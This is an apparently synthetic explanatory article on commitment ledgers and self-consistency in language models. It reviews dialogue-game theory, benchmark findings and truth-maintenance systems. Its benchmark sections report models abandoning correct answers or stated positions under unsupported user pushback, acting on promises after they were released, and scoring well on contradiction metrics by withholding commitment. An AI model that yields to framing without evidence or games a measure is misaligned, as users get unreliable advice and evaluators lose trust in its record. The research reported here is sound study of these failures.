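# Commitment Ledgers and the Self-Consistency of Language Models Across Sessions

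## What a commitment ledger is, and what a language model keeps between sessions

A commitment ledger is a lasting record of what a language model has asserted, recommended or promised, and of whether each statement still stands. Software keeps this record outside the model. It is useful because a language model produces each reply from its training and the text it is currently given. What the model told someone last week does not affect today's reply unless a program saved the statement and shows it to the model again. The ledgers that researchers now build for chat assistants and software agents borrow much of their design from the study of argument, where philosophers have used "commitment stores" since 1970 to track what each party to a debate has accepted.

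Suppose a student asks an assistant on Monday whether she should enrol in an evening course in statistics. The assistant recommends the course because she has never studied the subject and the job she wants requires it. On Tuesday she opens a new session, meaning a conversation with a fresh context, describes her situation in the same words and asks again. The assistant now advises against the course, though nothing about her, the job or the course has changed. The student will notice the reversal if she remembers Monday's answer, but the assistant can't notice it unless someone has built in a way to do so.

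### Three places where a statement can sit

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes three places where a system built on a language model can hold information: the weights, the context and external storage.

The weights are the numbers that training sets, and they hold a lossy compression of the training text. Language models are "stateless" only in the sense that ordinary use doesn't change these weights. A provider may later train on saved conversations, but that produces new weights. The context is the text that the model receives as input for the current reply. It includes the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents that the software has fetched. Its length is limited, and a statement can influence the reply only while it is in the context. External storage is everything the product keeps elsewhere, such as logs, user profiles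 and searchable collections of documents. Software around the model selects what to save there and what to copy back into the context.

On Monday evening, then, the recommendation was in the model's context. After the session ended, it remained only in a log, if anywhere. Tuesday's session used the same weights, but its context did not include the recommendation.

The assistant could not consult its earlier answer, and the same weights produced the opposite one because of how a model generates text. For each next token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes a probability for every candidate, and a separate rule picks one, usually with some randomness. Suppose that, given the student's question, the model recommends the course with probability *p* and otherwise advises against it. Two independent sessions then disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 18 percent at *p* = 0.9,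 a fairly settled leaning, and 42 percent at *p* = 0.7. An operator can turn the randomness down. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran tests at the zero setting and note that even this does not guarantee identical outputs from two calls to a commercial model.

Many assistants now have a memory feature, but Chen and colleagues describe these systems as mostly storing facts, preferences and events related to the user. Tuesday's session might well start with a record that the student has no statistics background and wants a certain job, but no record that the assistant recommended the course.

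Saving the complete history is not enough either. Chen and colleagues built pairs of conversation histories in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all cold sales pitches. In one history the user accepts, and in the other the user moves on without responding. Weeks later a sales pitch arrives, and the agent scores a point only if it declines the pitch in the first case and asks the user in the second. With the complete history available, an agent running on the model Qwen3.8-Flash got 14 percent of the pairs right, and one on DeepSeek-Flash got 7 percent. In another test, the researchers supplied the assistant's proposals, first without and then with a note of whether the user had accepted each one. Adding the note raised Qwen's score from 9 to 34 percent and DeepSeek's from 7 to 41, while a Gemini model stayed near zero. These are small, fast models in constructed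 scenarios, and even 41 percent is low. Still, the comparison isolates the effect of explicitly recording each statement's status, which a transcript does not do.

### Commitment stores

The word "commitment" comes from dialogue games, which are sets of rules for who may say what in an argument and what follows from saying it. The philosopher Charles Hamblin, in *Fallacies* (1970), reasoned that a speaker who has to stay consistent needs a store of earlier statements to test each new one against. *A dialogue model of belief* quotes his description of such stores, which "keep a running tally of a person's commitments". Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe extended the idea in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), where the rules depend on the kind of conversation.

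A game that Walton devised in 1984, after Hamblin's pattern, shows how little machinery the idea requires. *A dialogue model of belief* sets out its rules for the store:

- When a speaker states S, S enters that speaker's store.
- When a speaker says "no commitment S", S leaves it.
- The challenge "Why S?" places S in the hearer's store, unless S is there already or the hearer immediately disowns it.
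- If one speaker shows that T follows directly from the other's commitments, T enters the other's store as well, and the other may not withdraw it.

A player asked "S?" can reply S, not-S, or "no commitment S". The third reply lets the player retract S without denying it. For example, an assistant can withdraw its recommendation of the course without advising against it.

Walton and Krabbe also wanted to cover unstated commitments. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, reporting on their joint research, divides each store into a light side of explicit commitments and a dark side of those that others can only infer. His example is a conservative think tank that proposed a large public health-care programme. Critics said its general position committed it to small government, whatever it had said on record about health care. A ledger for a language model is based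 on the light side, because a transcript can settle what the model stated, while inferred entries remain open to dispute.

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) have already put language models under such rules. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, they built a debating platform on a game by the argumentation theorist Henry Prakken. A "claim" adds a proposition to the speaker's store, as does "since", which offers a reason. "Concede" adds the opponent's claim, and "retract" removes a proposition. The remaining moves, "why" and "question", demand a response. Debaters write freely, and a language model sorts each sentence into one of the moves and judges whether a new proposition merely rewords an old one. The debate ends when somebody retracts their own opening claim or concedes the opponent's, or when it reaches its limit on turns or time. Across 192 debates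 on one British political topic, crowdworkers ranked all nine model configurations as more persuasive than any of the 13 student debaters. Under the formal rules, the models did substantially worse and the students were competitive. The test is narrow, with one topic and few students, but it gives some reason to doubt that fluent debaters also defend their commitments well.

Promises need a further rule because, unlike an assertion, a promise belongs partly to the person who received it, so the speaker can't withdraw it alone. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, write a promise as a tuple ⟨*A*, *y*, *φ*, *α*⟩: agent *A* owes person *y* the action *α* once condition *φ* holds. If the assistant has told Alice that it will book a meeting room when the agenda is final, she can release it from that promise, as can anyone she names or the operator's policy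 authorizes. Alice's manager can't do so merely because they outrank her.

### Why commitments and not beliefs

A commitment is public. It follows from what a speaker has gone on record as accepting, and a transcript or videotape is evidence of it. Belief is more private, because people conceal what they believe and are sometimes wrong about it. A person's commitments and beliefs can also conflict. *A dialogue model of belief* borrows the example of a small investor who is convinced, deep down, that only the stockbroker is likely to win, but accepts the broker's forecast of enormous gains out of greed.

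Some computer scientists designed software agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, and wrote rules for the agents' conversations in those terms. Under one such rule, agent A may tell agent B something only if A believes it and can establish that B does not believe it. A programmer implementing this rule may have no way to determine what A believes, let alone what A believes about B. According to *A dialogue model of belief*, this problem led Munindar Singh and many other researchers to use commitments instead.

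The question of belief is even more contested for language models. Lin denies that current systems have unified beliefs or intentions and would reserve such words for carefully specified functional roles. Others describe the same systems as developing minds. We can establish that the assistant recommended a course of action on Monday and said the opposite on Tuesday without settling that dispute.

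*A dialogue model of belief* points out that lying means putting forward as true what one believes to be false, so commitments alone cannot define it. An auditor with a complete ledger could show that an assistant contradicted itself, but not whether it was insincere when it made either statement, because that depends on the model's internal states, and the ledger contains no evidence about those.

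If a commitment needs somebody to answer for it, the operator of a language model can do so, even though the model itself cannot pay damages or feel embarrassed. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin discusses, a tribunal held the airline liable for misinformation from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could bear separate responsibility. Similarly, a ledger's entries record what the model said, but responsibility for them rests with whoever operates the whole system, meaning the model, its ledger and the other software around it. Without the ledger and that software, the raw model has nothing to remind it of what it said in earlier sessions.

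### Four things called consistency

Researchers have no agreed definition of consistency in language models. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found that some researchers coined a definition to suit their own study, some used a very broad one and others gave none. The term covers at least four different properties, so a contradiction rate means little unless the reader knows which property the study measured.

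The student's case concerns repetition: does the model give the same answer to the same question? Testers send identical input many times and compare the outputs. Novikova and colleagues caution that a high randomness setting can exaggerate the inconsistency, because it forces the model to pick tokens that it would normally avoid. (Confusingly, "self-consistency" is also the usual name for majority voting, a technique that samples several answers to one question and keeps the commonest. Here it means only that a model's answers agree with one another.)

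A stricter test is to reword the question, which can expose inconsistencies that repeating it verbatim cannot. If X and Y mean the same thing, the answers *f*(X) and *f*(Y) should match, a property researchers call semantic consistency. For example, "Should I take the course?" and "Would you advise me to enrol?" should get the same advice.

Logical compatibility concerns answers to different questions. If a model affirms a statement, it should deny its negation. If it holds that X implies Y and Y implies Z, it should accept that X implies Z. An assistant that agrees both that the course is worth the fee and that it is a waste of money fails this test, even if it gives the same two answers every time, however the questions are worded.

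The last kind of consistency is the stability of stances and promises over time. The closest work in the survey is on moral consistency, which concerns whether a model preserves non-contradictory values across situations. With promises, an assistant's conduct may not match its words, as when it acknowledges that Alice no longer wants the room and books it anyway. Promises may also conflict even though each was reasonable when made. In Walton's example, a man in the middle of a critical business negotiation hears that his young daughter has fallen ill at day care. His commitments to job and family do not contradict each other as statements, but he cannot honour both that afternoon.

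None of these properties is the same as accuracy. Novikova and colleagues note that a model can be internally consistent and factually incorrect. An assistant that recommended every course to every student, for example, would be perfectly consistent. They also see some value in inconsistency when a user wants varied answers, as in brainstorming. A student choosing how to spend her evenings probably doesn't want varied answers.

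### Contradiction and change of mind

An assistant that never changed its advice would serve people badly, because circumstances change and first answers are sometimes wrong. A ledger therefore has to distinguish contradictions from legitimate revisions. In *Risk Agoras*, McBurney and Parsons (2000) describe a formal system for debates about whether a chemical causes cancer, in which participants who have asserted a claim must retract it before they can assert its negation. Under this rule, Tuesday's advice was a contradiction because Monday's recommendation was still in force. If the assistant had withdrawn that recommendation first, the store would never have contained both.

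A change of mind can follow the correct order and still be unreasonable. McBurney and Parsons let participants retract at any time, so an assistant could follow the rule and still reverse itself whenever a user sounded displeased. Walton's game is stricter, since a player may not withdraw a statement that an opponent has shown to follow from the player's other commitments. Suppose that on Monday the assistant accepted that the student has no statistics and that anyone in her position without statistics should take the course. To drop the recommendation, it would have to give up one of those premises, and the student could ask which one and why.

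A new argument can be a good reason to revise a commitment, even without new facts. Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025), in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, illustrate their dialogue game with an invented consultation among three medical experts. The first lists a patient's symptoms, mentions a family history of autoimmune disease, and diagnoses depression. A colleague thinks it looks like an underactive thyroid, because the patient has dry skin and that family history but lacks the headache and back pain common in depression. The first expert concedes that this might be right and recommends thyroid tests. Only the absence of headache and back pain was new. The other evidence came from his own opening statement, and the colleague's argument connected it to a different diagnosis. A ledger that allowed revision only for new facts would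 have recorded his change of view as a contradiction.

How freely a speaker may retract a commitment depends on the kind of conversation. In what Walton calls an inquiry, participants try to build on established premises so that nobody has to take anything back later, and the rules discourage retraction. Everyday discussion allows it more freely. Medical advice and a list of ideas for a birthday party presumably call for different rules on retraction.

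### What an entry holds

To support these distinctions, an entry needs six fields. For the student's course it might look like this:

| Field | What it holds | Monday's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The claim, recommendation or promise, in words that make sense on their own | The student should take the evening course in statistics |
| Speaker | Who made the statement and, for a promise, who received it | The assistant |
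| Date | When the speaker made it | Monday |
| Source | The passage of conversation where it occurs | The assistant's reply to her first question |
| Justification | Links to the entries that it rests on | She has no statistics; the job requires statistics |
| Standing | Whether it is in force, withdrawn, replaced or fulfilled | In force |

Existing ledgers cover part of this. Chen and colleagues propose one that records the kind of arrangement, who proposed it, the type of action, its content, its scope, any previous version and the evidence in the dialogue. Each entry is marked as confirmed, scoped, pending, revised or rejected. An assistant's proposal remains pending until the user accepts it, which guards against a common failure. The researchers audited two personal agents and found that, of the unacknowledged proposals the agents retained, between 86 and 100 percent were stored as confirmed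 information or facts about the user. Wei and colleagues let an agent record what it promised and to whom, whether the promise is open, released, done or on hold, and who caused the latest change. Neither design has a dedicated field for justification, presumably because both concern arrangements and promises more than conclusions that rest on premises.

A ledger can do harm if it omits whether a promise still stands. In a simulated workplace chat, Wei and colleagues measured how often a model carried out a promise after someone entitled to release it from the promise had done so. They then showed several models, at every turn, a note listing each open promise and whom the agent owed it to. The error rate rose from 53 to 74 percent for Gemma-4-12B and from 21 to 37 percent for gpt-6-luna. Both models acted on a stale entry, which was correct when written but still listed the promise as open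 after the release. When the researchers added a line recording the release, the rates fell to 32 and 3 percent. The incomplete note made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B, and Llama-3.1-8B did not improve even with the release on record.

Running a ledger takes four steps. Recording means picking the commitments out of a conversation and filling in the fields. Checking means comparing a new statement with the entries in force, either before the model makes it or soon after. Withdrawing means changing an entry's standing, then using the justification field to trace whatever depended on it. Truth-maintenance systems, programs from an earlier era of AI research, did this automatically. Reading back means copying the relevant entries into the context of a later session. On Tuesday, this would have put Monday's recommendation and its two reasons in the model's context before it answered the student.

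## How often language models contradict themselves

The frequency of reversals like the one on Tuesday depends on what happens between the two answers. When researchers ask recent models the same question in separate sessions, roughly one pair of answers in eight differs. Within a single conversation, the earlier answer is still in the context, which should help the model stay consistent. But some models change position far more often there, because the user's next message gives them something new to react to.

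### The same question in separate sessions

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) report the measurement closest to the student's case in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*. They gave eight models from six laboratories a survey of 42 questions on topics such as human nature, free will and the source of morality, with 119 possible positions in total. Each model took the survey ten times. They sent each question in a separate call, with no memory of earlier answers, and shuffled the options each time so that a habit of picking the first one would not be mistaken for a consistent view.

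The self-disagreement rate is the probability that a model selects different options on the same question in two administrations of the survey, averaged over the 42 questions. Ten administrations form 45 pairs. If a model picks one option nine times and another once, nine of those pairs differ, so that question's rate is 20 percent.

Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of self-contradiction, at 5 percent. A model would get that rate if it gave one stray answer on ten or eleven of the questions and the same answer every time on the rest. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest rate, at 21 percent, slightly more than a model would get with one stray answer on every question. On average, models contradicted themselves 13 percent of the time, more than half as often as two different models disagreed with each other (22 percent).

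These rates don't carry over directly to advice about evening courses. Many of the questions have no settled answer, and the researchers switched off extended thinking, the reasoning some models can write out before they reply. Some questions also allow several selections, and any difference between two sets of selections counts as a disagreement. A model that only adds an option the second time is therefore counted as disagreeing with itself, even though it hasn't contradicted its first answer. On the other hand, all eight models gave the same verdict every time on 53 of the 119 positions, so the instability on the other 66 is higher than the average.

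When Lopez-Sola and colleagues paraphrased the items in a companion questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe and interesting, the scores moved by an average of only 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Operator instructions had more effect than wording, at least on the 42-question survey. Telling a model "You are a tax accountant" shifted its answers on many positions, including some about authority and nature that have no obvious link to tax. If the student had asked her question through two products with different instructions, she might have received opposite advice even from the same model with no randomness.

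Other tests from 2026 also find wide gaps in consistency between models. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged persuasive replies to a post in three runs with different random seeds. GPT-5.5 gave the same judgement in all three runs in 89.8 percent of cases, and MiniMax-M2.5 did so in 58.5 percent. The much older Qwen2.5-72B reached 92 percent, so newer models weren't reliably steadier. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models answer two questions in place of 340 survey respondents, ten times for each respondent. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other.

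Models with similar scores on a single run can differ in consistency. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the first-run scores of GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6-Sol had overlapping margins of error. Over repeated runs, Astra solved all 25 problems every time, whereas Sol solved 16 in all three of its runs and missed the other nine at least once.

A model can repeat its answers reliably and still contradict itself. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares models with people on pairs of opposite personality statements, and counts a contradiction when a respondent endorses both or rejects both. People do this about 8 percent of the time. One of the models, Scout, repeated its answers more reliably than people did but also endorsed opposites more often. Asking a model the same question twice would not have revealed this. It would also miss contradictions that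 appear only across several logically linked questions, and cases where a model keeps a conclusion after someone withdraws the evidence for it.

### Keeping a position under questioning

Within one conversation, a model can refer back to what it said earlier, so a change of position calls for an explanation. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) is a conceptual framework, without measurements or thresholds, for judging whether a system remains the same interlocutor over time. For stability of stance, it requires a system to keep its positions on facts and values unless it explicitly revises them and gives a rationale, with updated evidence where that applies. If a new prompt conflicts with an earlier commitment, the system should acknowledge the conflict instead of quietly hedging.

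In Natangelo's example, a model states at turn 5 that vaccines do not cause autism. At turn 8 the user says, without offering evidence, that they do. The model replies that the user may be right because there are debates, and does not mention its earlier statement. A proper correction should also carry over to later answers. Natangelo describes a user with favism, an inherited condition in which certain drugs can destroy red blood cells. The model suggests aspirin and drops it when the user objects, but it does not apply the reason for the objection to its next suggestion, an antibiotic that carries the same risk.

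Ratnakar and Raghavendra (2025), in *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs*, measured how often models change their stance during a conversation. They built 1,180 conversations on contentious topics in 12 domains, including vaccines, nutrition and data privacy. Each conversation has 15 questions that support, challenge or reverse the premise. Before each answer, the model wrote a web query and received the top 20 pages along with the conversation so far. A second model, GPT-4o, then labelled the answer as supportive, critical, balanced or unclear.

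In a conversation with 15 answers, the label can change up to 14 times. At temperature zero, the setting that minimizes randomness, Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 1.9 changes per conversation, Llama-4-Maverick 5.4, and GPT-4o-mini 9.2, about two-thirds of the maximum. At a temperature of 1.0, the averages were 1.8, 5.6 and 9.2. Sampling noise therefore explains very few of the changes, and most must come from the questions and the pages retrieved for them.

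A label can change without a contradiction, however. A question that asks for evidence against a claim invites a critical answer, and a move from "balanced" to "critical" counts as much as a full reversal. The count also leaves out whether the model acknowledged the change, which Natangelo's criteria depend on. Newer models have since replaced all three that Ratnakar and Raghavendra tested.

That study's main measure, the Chameleon Score, is harder to use than the raw counts. It is the root mean square of how often the model changed its stance, how confident its answers were when it did, and the share of its sources that it had already cited. A model that never changed its stance but drew 80 percent of its citations from earlier turns would score 0.46, which counts as notable instability on the study's scale. The published scores also don't fit the formula. GPT-4o-mini's stance changes and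 repeated sources alone would give it a score of at least 0.59, but its reported score is 0.51.

A medical study offers a cleaner test, because its questions have known answers. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions from two medical examination collections and from the clinical case challenges published in the journal JAMA. They tested 17 models on these questions in two ways. In the first, the model saw all the options at once. In the second, it chose between the right answer and one wrong answer, then saw the remaining wrong answers one at a time. At each step they asked whether it would like to stick to its original answer or switch, without arguing for the new option or claiming that it was correct.

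A model passes the second version only if it holds the right answer to the end, so small risks accumulate. At 90 percent per step, for instance, it would survive three steps 73 percent of the time. Average accuracy on one of the examination collections, MedQA, fell from 57 percent with all options visible to 41 percent with the options in sequence. The researchers also removed the right answer and replaced it with "None of the Above", so that the model had to keep abstaining while wrong suggestions arrived. Finally, they took cases where a model had abstained correctly and offered it either another wrong answer or the right one. The results for five of the larger models on the JAMA cases, in percent, were:

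| Model | Right answer, all options at once | Right answer kept to the end | Abstention kept to the end | Switched to a wrong suggestion | Switched to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 76.2 | 49.0 | 20.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2 | 52.5 | 19.2 | 53.0 | 94.4 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 67.2 | 37.8 | 25.8 | 59.7 | 93.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 61.3 | 60.2 | 19.2 | 46.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 60.7 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 47.2 | 47.2 |

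GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, almost always kept a correct answer but kept a correct abstention in only half the cases. It accepted right suggestions more than four times as often as wrong ones. (The paper's text assigns these switching rates to MedQA, but its table lists them under the JAMA cases.) Qwen-3 32B accepted right and wrong suggestions equally often, which Guo and colleagues call blind switching. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 models were less accurate with all the options visible, at 54 and 57 percent, but their results in the other four columns were within one point of the 32B model's. The format of the stick-or-switch prompt may therefore have affected the Qwen-3 results more than the medical content did.

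The paper also reports how far abstention fell from its level when all options were visible. The baseline column in the table of these drops repeats the accuracy figures for ordinary questions, so the final abstention rates are more reliable than the drops.

### Holding on to an early assumption

Models can also fail by sticking too closely to what they said before. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarizing, and split each into pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time. One asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs at 20 an hour, and the last message adds that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before that message will say three hours, and should then withdraw that answer and say five when it learns about the melting.

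The researchers ran each instruction ten times with each of 15 models, for more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Spreading an instruction over several turns lowered performance by 39 percent on average, and performance fell even with only two turns. When the researchers instead put all the pieces into one message as a list, models kept 95 percent of their original performance, so splitting the instruction into pieces did little harm by itself.

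Most of the loss was in reliability. A model's 90th-percentile score across runs of the same instruction fell by 16 percent, while the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and colleagues attribute this partly to models that propose complete solutions too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and keep relying on those first attempts after new information arrives. They measured task success, so a model could score poorly without contradicting itself, for example by sticking to its three hours.

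Repeating the user's messages helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 percent when it received the whole instruction at once and 59 percent when it received the pieces one at a time. Restating all earlier pieces at every turn raised the lower score to 65 percent, and restating them all at the end raised it to 77 percent. The last method is hard to apply because nobody knows in advance which message will be the user's last.

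Developers have replaced most of the models in that study, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 39 to 33 percent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python programming. Laban suspects the losses are larger with real users, who sometimes change their minds midway.

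Changing one condition at a time helps to separate three faults in these experiments. The first is random variation, in which identical inputs produce different answers. Lowering the temperature reduces it. When GPT-4o received its instructions all at once, the gap between its good and bad runs shrank from 18 points at a temperature of 1.0 to 3 points at zero. The second is yielding to the user, in which the model changes its answer because the framing changed, although the evidence did not. The Chameleon counts suggest that temperature barely affects this fault. The third is keeping an early assumption, in which the model gives a worse answer when it receives the same information in instalments than when it receives it all at once.

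One fault can also worsen another. When instructions came in pieces, a gap of around 30 points remained even with both the model and the simulated user at temperature zero. Outputs can still vary slightly at that setting, so the gap may arise because a tiny difference in an early reply leads to a different assumption, which every later reply builds on. A ledger that recorded "three hours" as settled could make that worse.

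### Long interactions

The tests described so far involve at most a few dozen messages. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called NCP-Bench to test interactions of up to 100 turns. One model narrates an interactive story based on the synopsis of one of 100 films, while another plays a character and tries to break the plot, for instance by accusing somebody before the evidence exists. Each story starts with a list of facts and a fixed set of commitments. Some commitments must hold throughout a stretch of the story, such as "the player remains undercover until exposed". Others require one event to precede another, or the story to eventually reach a certain goal.

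After every turn, an auditing program built on Gemini-2.5-Flash compares the narrator's text with the facts and commitments. If it detects a conflict, it checks again, and the run ends if the conflict is confirmed. Otherwise, the program adds the new facts to its list and marks outdated ones as negated, much as in a commitment ledger.

After 20 turns, the auditor had found no conflict in 42 of the 100 stories by GPT-5.2, the best of the six models. If the risk were the same at every turn, this 42 percent survival rate would correspond to a conflict in about 4 percent of turns. Across all six models, only 3.5 percent of the 600 runs reached turn 100 without a conflict, and only isolated runs achieved every goal the story required.

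Failures other than contradictions also lower the survival rate. A run ends if the narrator ignores what the player has just done, and this happened in 31 percent of GPT-5.2's runs. Contradictions of established facts occurred in 40 percent of them, compared with 55 to 68 percent for the other models. In a typical contradiction, the list of facts placed a character on a bridge, and the narrator then described the same character in a doorway without explaining how they got there.

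The auditor is a language model and can make mistakes. Human experts reviewed 100 results for GPT-4o-mini and disputed only four of the factual conflicts. Two other auditing models found factual conflicts at rates of 60 and 67 percent, close to the original auditor's 64 percent. The rates for broken plot commitments varied more, from 26 to 41 percent.

The hostile player accounts for only part of the difficulty. With a cooperative player, GPT-4o-mini lasted 46 turns on average instead of 22, and 19 of its 100 runs reached the limit instead of three. It still contradicted established facts in 56 percent of runs. Adding HiAgent, a memory system that summarizes earlier steps, cut the model's conflicts with plot commitments from 26 to 4 percent. But factual contradictions stayed at about 60 percent, and the share of runs in which the model ignored the player's action rose from 13 to 38 percent.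 Ma and colleagues suspect that the summaries lose details of what the player did.

GPT-5.2's lead is also partly due to its slower pace, because a narrator that establishes fewer facts has fewer to contradict. It lasted 33 turns on average and covered 10 percent of the plot, while DeepSeek-V3.2 covered 15 percent in 16 turns, or about three times as much per turn.

### Consistency by abstention

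In the extreme case, a model that asserts nothing never contradicts itself. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, propose a way to detect this. They give a model some premises and ask two questions: whether a statement φ follows from them, and whether its negation ¬φ follows. For each question, they take the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers YES and NO and rescale them to sum to one. No sampling is involved, so the result has no random variation. Writing p(φ) and p(¬φ) for the two probabilities of YES, they define:

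- the commitment score, c = p(φ) + p(¬φ)
- the contradiction score, v = max(0, c − 1)

A model shouldn't rate both φ and ¬φ as following from the same premises, so any total above 1 counts as a contradiction. But a total of 1 or less always gives a contradiction score of zero, even if the reasoning is poor.

Suppose the premises are that every evening course includes a free textbook and that statistics is an evening course, and φ is "The statistics course includes a free textbook". Three imaginary assistants might respond as follows:

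| Assistant | p(φ) | p(¬φ) | Commitment score | Contradiction score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0 | Uncertain |
| B | 0.92 | 0.78 | 1.70 | 0.70 | True |
| C | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | True |

The last column uses Mohammad and Hasan's rule, which counts an answer as committed if its probability is at least 0.60 and at least 0.10 higher than the other answer's. A and C do equally well on contradictions, although A would be useless to a student deciding whether to buy the book. The commitment score distinguishes them, but it can't show that C is right, because an assistant with C's two probabilities swapped would have the same scores and the wrong answer.

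Assistants A and B resemble two real models. On 204 logic problems, Qwen2.5-3B had an average commitment score of 0.115 and the lowest contradiction score of the four models in the main comparison. It committed itself on only 15 problems (7.4 percent) and got 12 of them right. TinyLlama-1.1B committed itself on 79 percent, contradicted itself to some degree on every problem, and was right on about a third of those where it committed. Newer models have long since replaced these tiny ones, and the largest in the study had only 8 billion parameters. The rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the scores can be calculated the same way for a model of any size.

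Low commitment is correct on 62 of the 204 problems, where the premises do not settle whether the conclusion is true and the right answer to both questions is NO. A perfect reasoner would score 0 on these and 1 on the other 142, for an average of 0.70. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 0.67, but it contradicted itself on 46 percent of the problems. Its average was close to the ideal because it overcommitted on some problems and undercommitted on others. Qwen2.5-3B withheld a decision more than 90 percent of the time whether the right answer was true, false or uncertain, so its caution did not depend on the evidence.

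The other measures have the same blind spot. An assistant that gave a "balanced" answer to all 15 questions in a Chameleon conversation would show no changes of stance. Lopez-Sola and colleagues left Claude Haiku 4.5 out of their results because it declined to complete either questionnaire. If they had counted each refusal as an answer, its self-disagreement rate would have been zero.

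## Truth maintenance and belief revision in classical AI

An assistant that gives definite advice will sometimes have to withdraw some of it and work out which of its other statements relied on what it withdrew. AI researchers in the 1970s and 1980s met the same problem in programs that diagnosed electronic circuits and searched for solutions to equations. These programs drew conclusions from guesses that often turned out to be wrong. Starting again would discard conclusions that didn't depend on the bad guess, while carrying on would leave some conclusions without support. One solution was a second program that recorded the reasons for every conclusion. Meanwhile, philosophers and logicians wrote down rules that any rational change of belief should obey.

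### The reasoner and the record-keeper

Jon Doyle described a truth-maintenance system in a master's thesis at MIT in 1978 and a paper in 1979. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, calls it an independent module that maintained beliefs for general problem-solving systems. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) explains how the work is divided between the maintenance system and a reasoner, which de Kleer calls the problem solver. The reasoner holds all the knowledge of the subject and draws every inference. It passes each inference to the maintenance system as a justification, which lists the statements used and the statement concluded. The maintenance system stores the justifications and works out which statements the justifications currently support, and the reasoner consults the result before choosing its next inference.

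Only the reasoner uses the content of the statements. From "every lab machine runs Linux" and "this server is a lab machine", it can infer that the server runs Linux. The maintenance system receives three opaque symbols and a note that the third follows from the first two, so it cannot detect a contradiction by itself. If one entry is "this server has a graphics card" and another is "this server has no graphics card", the reasoner has to mark the two as contradictory. Doyle (1983) came to prefer the term "reason maintenance" as "a less deceptive name". Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, complains that many accounts wrongly credit his system with keeping beliefs consistent.

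De Kleer uses an artificial search problem to show how much calculation the records save. The reasoner must make three choices, each between two options. Every option requires a long calculation, and certain results must differ. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 calculations. A program that backs up to its latest choice whenever it gets stuck needs 14. Eight of those are avoidable, because they repeat earlier calculations or explore combinations that the program could already have ruled out. A program that records what each result depended on needs only six, one for each option.

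### A worked example in Doyle's system

Consider an assistant that is choosing software for a data project and has arrived at five statements:

- A: The data set is small.
- B: The server has no graphics card.
- E: The budget allows one machine.
- C: The project should use a single machine. This rests on A and, separately, on E.
- D: The project should use library L. This rests on B and C together.

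Doyle's system creates a node for each statement and labels it "in" if the statement has valid support and "out" if it does not. A justification has the form (I, O, c). The conclusion c holds when every node in the list I is in and every node in the list O is out. None of the justifications here needs the second list, so O is empty throughout:

- ({}, {}, A), ({}, {}, B) and ({}, {}, E)
- ({A}, {}, C) and ({E}, {}, C)
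- ({B, C}, {}, D)

The first three have no conditions, so A, B and E go in immediately as premises. Because A is in, C goes in too, and the system records A as C's current support. B and C together then bring in D.

Suppose the data set turns out to be larger than the assistant thought. The reasoner withdraws A by deleting its only justification, and A goes out. C loses its current support, but its other justification is still valid because E is in. So C stays in, now supported by E, and D stays in too. If the reasoner later withdraws E, C has no valid justification left and goes out. D goes out too, because it needs both B and C.

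| Node | At the start | After withdrawing A | After also withdrawing E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | in | out | out |
| B | in | in | in |
| E | in | in | out |
| C | in, supported by A | in, supported by E | out |
| D | in, supported by B and C | in, supported by B and C | out |

"Out" means only that the system has no valid reason for a statement. As with retraction in Walton's game, D being out in the last column does not mean that library L is a bad choice. The system keeps the justifications of nodes that are out, so if the budget limit returns, E comes back in, and C and D do too as a result, without the reasoner having to infer anything again.

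Support must not be circular. Suppose library L works only on a single machine, so the reasoner has added a justification from D to C. After it withdraws A and E, C could rest on D while D rests on B and C. Every justification would be satisfied, but the two recommendations would depend on each other. Doyle's definition of a legal state excludes this by requiring each node that is in to have an argument that starts from nodes with no conditions to meet and uses only nodes already established. C and D have no such argument, so they go out.

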